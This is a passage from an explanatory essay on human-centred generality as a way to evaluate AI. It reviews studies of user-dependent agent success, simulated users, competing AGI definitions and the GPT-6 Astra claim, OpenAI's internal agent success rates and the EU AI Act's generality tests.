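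The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for white Americans who speak Standard American English, but 39.4% for Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was wider among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 people. Young adults in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria had success rates between 41.0% and 49.2%, with no significant differences between countries.

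Everyone in this study had the same agent and drew tasks from the same pool of 18, so differences in what people need from a model cannot explain the result. The most likely explanation is how they asked or how the agent responded.

### Whether the gap is closing

The best evidence on whether better models need less from their users comes from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025). Merali gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks from their professions. Each person worked either unaided or with one of 13 models of different sizes and ages, and experienced professionals graded the results out of 7.

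On analysis and writing tasks, people without AI received an average grade of 3.52. The models' own answers improved by about half a point for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best averaged above 6. But people using the models averaged about 4.35, whichever model they had. Users of weak models improved the drafts they received, while users of the strongest models made theirs worse. A grade of 5 or more doubled a participant's pay, so users of the best models could probably have earned more by submitting the model's answer unchanged.

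The gap in quality widened as models improved. But each year of model progress also cut users' time per task by about 8%, which is a gain in utility under HCG. Merali notes that participants had a plain chat window with very limited tools. The result may not apply to current agents that carry out a whole job.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with access to several leading models did better than beginners without them on seven of eight benchmarks, but the models alone often did better than the beginners using them. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which people working with AI did not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone. The paper suggests that people need feedback on their results to learn when to rely on the AI, but its evidence is a tentative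 comparison between studies.

People may learn to hand such work over completely. Their results would then move towards the model's stand-alone score, which would predict them better. They would still have to describe the job properly and decide whether to accept the result, and participants in the medical trial had trouble with both.

In medicine, no one seems to have published a repeat of that trial with newer models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, from November 2026, tested GPT-5.5 and two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems, but without users. GPT-5.5 did best, and all three models sometimes underestimated how urgent a problem was. A newer model might help patients more by asking about symptoms they forgot to mention, but only a trial with people could show whether it does.

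### The cost of testing with people

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) want developers to focus on how well people and AI work together, but they acknowledge in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that user studies are slow and expensive. Researchers need ethical approval, and differences in participants' skill and motivation make results noisier and harder to reproduce. They suggest that laboratories could share testing platforms and recruit participants through crowdsourcing, and that language models could replace some of the users.

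Simulated users have had mixed results. Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate the participants in their study, using conversations that covered 60% of the questions, and tested it on the rest. Training raised the correlation with real users' accuracy from 0.41 to 0.63 when the simulated user talked to GPT-4o, and from 0.39 to 0.65 when it talked to Llama-3.1-8b. The free-text test, which has no simulated user, reached 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Llama-3.1-8b on the same questions. The trained simulator's correlation was therefore higher by 0.14 for GPT-4o but only 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8b, and training it took thousands of real conversations.

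Simulators without such training tend to be too easy to deal with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were more cooperative than the people, gave their details up front and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake, which inflated the agent's success rate. On a 100-point index of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users.

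In the medical trial, Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients, which named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants, and did poorly on different scenarios. Seshadri and colleagues found that success rates with simulated users differed from those with real users by an average of 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. The agent also served speakers of African American Vernacular English worst, so tests with simulated users would be least accurate for the people who had the most trouble with it.

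Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of testing, which seems a sensible response to this evidence:

1. Stand-alone benchmarks screen every model for basic capabilities.
2. Simulated users and other substitutes help developers to improve a design quickly.
3. Real participants test systems that are close to release, or provide a baseline in a new field.

Tests with real users can also mislead. *When Both Sides Adapt* gives an invented example in which an old and a new model both write a usable email for 90% of routine requests. The new model writes more excellent emails, and it succeeds on 70% of difficult requests, against 30% for the old. Users who receive an excellent email follow up with a difficult request, so the new model gets 80 difficult requests in the second round and the old model only 10. Over both rounds, the new model's success rate is 81% and the old model's 87%, although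 the new model is at least as good on both kinds of request. A trial that counted only successes would therefore favour the old model, an error that a test with fixed prompts would avoid.

The same paper shows that the two methods must agree if the new model's lead on a fixed set of prompts outweighs the effect of any change in what users ask for. That effect depends on how unevenly the model performs across requests. Developers can estimate these quantities from records of past use. If the lead is big enough, they can skip the live trial for that decision and spend the money on cases where the stand-alone scores are close.

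## What the definition says about AGI claims

The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) is disputed, but it roughly means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Schellaert and colleagues do not propose a level of HCG at which a system would qualify, and their formula has no natural cut-off because it gives a separate figure for each user. Using HCG to judge claims that AGI has arrived therefore means taking the formula further than they did, though they expect evaluation practices like theirs to be "characteristic for the evaluation of general artificial intelligence in the future".

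### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter (2018) defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Proving that a system meets this definition would require a list of the work that people do for pay, and evidence that the system, with little help, does most of it better than they do. The charter does not define "most", and the answer could depend on whether it is measured as a share of occupations, tasks or wages.

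In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. They rate how well a system performs compared with skilled adults, and separately whether it handles one kind of task or a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. "Competent AGI" starts at the median skilled adult. "Expert AGI" starts at the 90th percentile, as Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* Autonomy has its own scale, from a tool under a person's full control to an agent that acts alone, so a system could be AGI without ever acting alone. Todd adds that the paper's 2025 update placed the systems of that time at "emerging" AGI, one level below competent.

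Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), take a well-educated adult as the standard. They divide cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists use to organise human mental abilities into a hierarchy. A system that scored 100% would be AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, and both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

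All three definitions compare a machine with a person doing the same work. HCG compares a person who has the machine with the same person working without it, and the two comparisons can easily give different results. A system at the 40th percentile on every task is not competent AGI, but it could help someone at the 20th percentile with everything they do. Someone who cannot explain what they want may get little use from a system at the 95th percentile.

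Morris and colleagues nearly made this point in *Levels of AGI*. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert-level in theory but perhaps only competent in practice, because most people struggle to write prompts that produce its best images.

### The claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, objected in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

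HCG would also require them to specify a user. Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He presumably meant this as an opinion, but HCG would allow it as a description of his own experience with Astra. Other people would learn little from it, because few of them share his tasks or his knowledge of the system.

The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. One was ARC-AGI-3, in which a system explores unfamiliar environments, works out the goal and plans how to reach it, with no instructions in ordinary language. Like Legg and Hutter's measure, this removes the prompt. Doing well at it is impressive and may help users, since a system that is good at inferring goals should cope better with vague requests. But a system can discover a game's goal by exploring, whereas it may be able to learn a user's purpose only by asking.

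Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software that connects models to the test, and 99.9% with an adapter that kept OpenAI's reasoning state between requests. In the HCG formula, M includes such an adapter, so these are two different systems. Anyone making a claim about "GPT-6 Astra" therefore has to specify which version people get.

Nobody needs ARC-AGI-3's environments solved at work, so the claim would also need evidence about ordinary tasks. An average score across those tasks would not be enough. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe frontier models as "jagged", meaning that they are expert-level at many hard tasks but can't do some that most people find simple. Two people with different jobs could reasonably disagree about whether such a model is general.

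It is less clear how much the wording of instructions matters. Anthropic found that success with its coding agent, Claude Code, depended on how well people understood the problem they were solving, not on whether they had trained as programmers. Experts did only modestly better than people with intermediate knowledge. These findings lend some support to claims that a system is general for many people, although people seeking help with an unfamiliar subject are still at a disadvantage.

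A testable version of the September claim might be that, for 90% of working adults, Astra saves time on at least 90% of the cognitive tasks they need to do when they use their own prompts. These percentages are arbitrary, but anyone could check the claim by recruiting a sample of working adults.

Academics had argued about AGI earlier in the year. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they urged readers to "make fair comparisons and avoid anthropocentric biases". Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that they had confused performance on individual tasks with intelligence, and had changed what AGI historically meant. HCG cannot settle this dispute, because it is deliberately anthropocentric and does not depend on whether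 a useful answer comes from real intelligence or from a statistical approximation of it.

### Whether generality requires autonomy

Schellaert and colleagues contrast HCG with "fully autonomous" generality and argue that prompted models are human-centred "in a way that autonomous ones are not", which leaves room for a different account of autonomous systems. When they wrote, it was easy to tell which account applied, because GPT-3 continued a piece of text and stopped. Current agents start from a prompt but may then work for hours, using other software and correcting their own mistakes.

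The case against applying HCG to agents is that the user now contributes very little. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, found that the company's Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, the share who submitted at least one request for a task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

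Instructions can also be broad. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimates Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude counted as leading when it completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If a sentence or two is enough to start a day's work, differences in phrasing may matter much less than they did with GPT-3.

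Another objection is that HCG gives almost no weight to problems that few users pose. In November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years (VentureBeat, *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days*, 2026). The probability of needing such a proof is zero for almost everyone, so two models that differ only in whether they can produce it would get the same HCG score for nearly every user. The formula also counts only the benefit to the person who writes the prompt, so it leaves out the benefit to mathematicians who never used the model. Similarly, a model that could help one malicious user do great damage might look harmless in an average over ordinary users.

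One point in HCG's favour is that someone still has to choose the task, state it and check the result. VentureBeat reports that human researchers set the agenda for the November work, supplied the initial strategies and had to interpret the results. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, an earlier report from September 2026, shows that people also set priorities and judged which results to pursue, and that very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tentatively reports that research without a well-defined goal remains difficult for agents.

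Users have also found ways to reduce this effort. About 27% of the Codex users Johnston and colleagues studied had "skills", which are saved, shareable instructions for complex workflows. Schellaert and colleagues would call this reusability, although someone still has to write the instructions.

Checking can take a lot of effort. OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026. According to The Rundown AI, the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Machine-verified proofs take much less effort to check, since a person only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem, but most work has no equivalent of a proof checker.

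This defence shows that an agent's usefulness depends on its user, but not that its generality does. A client who hires an architect has to describe the building and inspect the plans, and a bad description leads to a bad building, but nobody concludes that the architect's intelligence varies from client to client. Someone who defines AGI as what a system can do can agree that users bear every burden Schellaert and colleagues list, and still measure AGI without taking users into account.

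Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "autonomous". It can mean that a system finishes a task without help, or that it chooses its own goals. HCG already rewards finishing tasks without help, because less steering means less effort for the user. Its formula cannot represent a system choosing its own goals, since it needs a person with a task and a prompt. But generality does not seem to require a system to choose its own goals, and *Levels of AGI* does not require it either. Finishing varied tasks without help is better evidence of generality, and a test without users can measure it directly.

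### OpenAI's researchers as a user group

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) gives figures on how well agents do with tasks from a real group of users, OpenAI's own research staff. The researchers chose the tasks and wrote the instructions, so these figures come closer to measuring HCG than a benchmark with fixed questions does.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The table adds a calculation of how long a researcher should be willing to spend on the request and the checks. The calculation assumes that tasks in the two bands take three and six hours, that a failed attempt saves nothing, and that the researcher always notices a failure and does the work herself.

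| Human time for the task | Success, March | Success, October | Time worth spending, March | Time worth spending, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 41 minutes | 83 minutes |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 47 minutes | 126 minutes |

For example, an agent with a 46% chance of completing a three-hour task saves 83 minutes on average, before subtracting the researcher's own effort. If she needs 20 minutes to explain the task and 40 to check the result, delegating it would have lost her time in March and saved her time in October. An agent can therefore be worth using even if it fails more often than it succeeds. The calculation leaves out the time an agent may save when it needs a little help, so it understates the benefit in that respect.

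The improvement may not all be due to better models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agent, and people who learn which tasks suit an agent will see more successes even if the agent stays the same. This is an example of the cognitive loop. Under HCG, that learning is a real gain for the researchers, but it isn't evidence that the system itself became more general.

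Even within one company, the success rate depends on the choice of tasks. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on an estimated 79% of requests to monitor training runs, but on only 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. A researcher who delegated four monitoring jobs for every coding job would see a success rate of about 68%, which would fall to about 36% if the proportions were reversed.

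These figures also leave out tasks that researchers never delegated because they expected the agent to fail. Such tasks do not lower the success rate, but under HCG they would count as needs of the person that the model did not meet.

A survey in the same report comes closer to measuring utility. In a hypothetical trade, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents. Respondents could consider the effort of prompting and checking, which a success rate doesn't measure. However, the survey had only 101 respondents, according to The Rundown AI, and all of them worked at a company that sells such agents. Interviewees complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop".

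Few other users could afford to work this way. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Schellaert and colleagues include the cost of running the system in their diagram of the prompting process. An office worker who had to pay this much for the same agents might find them worth nothing.

### "Significant generality" in European law

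The European Union's AI Act has placed obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. Such a model must display "significant generality" and perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently. As a rough guide in the Act's explanatory text, a model qualifies if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and has learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision.

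Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, propose testing what a model can do instead. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, though it does not represent the Commission's position. Their method first excludes models that cannot take instructions for varied tasks. It then tests the rest in four areas:

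- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

The tests use Zhou and colleagues' demand scales and their method of scoring a model's abilities. Burden and colleagues recommend adjusting the scales to the performance of a human population. Regulators would then average the scores or require a model to pass in a set number of areas, such as three out of four. The second option rewards breadth more directly than the HCG formula does.

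Burden and colleagues tried several thresholds on existing models without settling on one. They suggest that 4.0 captures what people intuitively regard as general-purpose, and give GPT-4o as an example. In their table, GPT-4o averages 3.90, so it would narrowly fail if regulators used averages. The disagreement with the Act's rough guide is much larger. Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, averages 1.61, far below any threshold they tried.

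The method does not use HCG, even though three of the study's four authors also wrote the HCG paper. It requires "fully autonomous, hands-off" testing to limit the variation that human help would introduce. Burden and colleagues recognise that a good interface lets users correct a model's errors and guide it, and they recommend that regulators specify which tools a model may use during the tests.

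Leaving users out makes sense for this purpose. A provider needs to know whether the law applies to its model, and the answer can't vary from one customer to another. Providers might also choose whichever users gave them the result they wanted. But regulators could account for the different ways people phrase questions without having users take part in the test. Burden and colleagues already want testers to paraphrase the questions, to see whether a model's performance drops. If those paraphrases came from a representative sample of Europeans, the test would also show whose wording the model handles badly.
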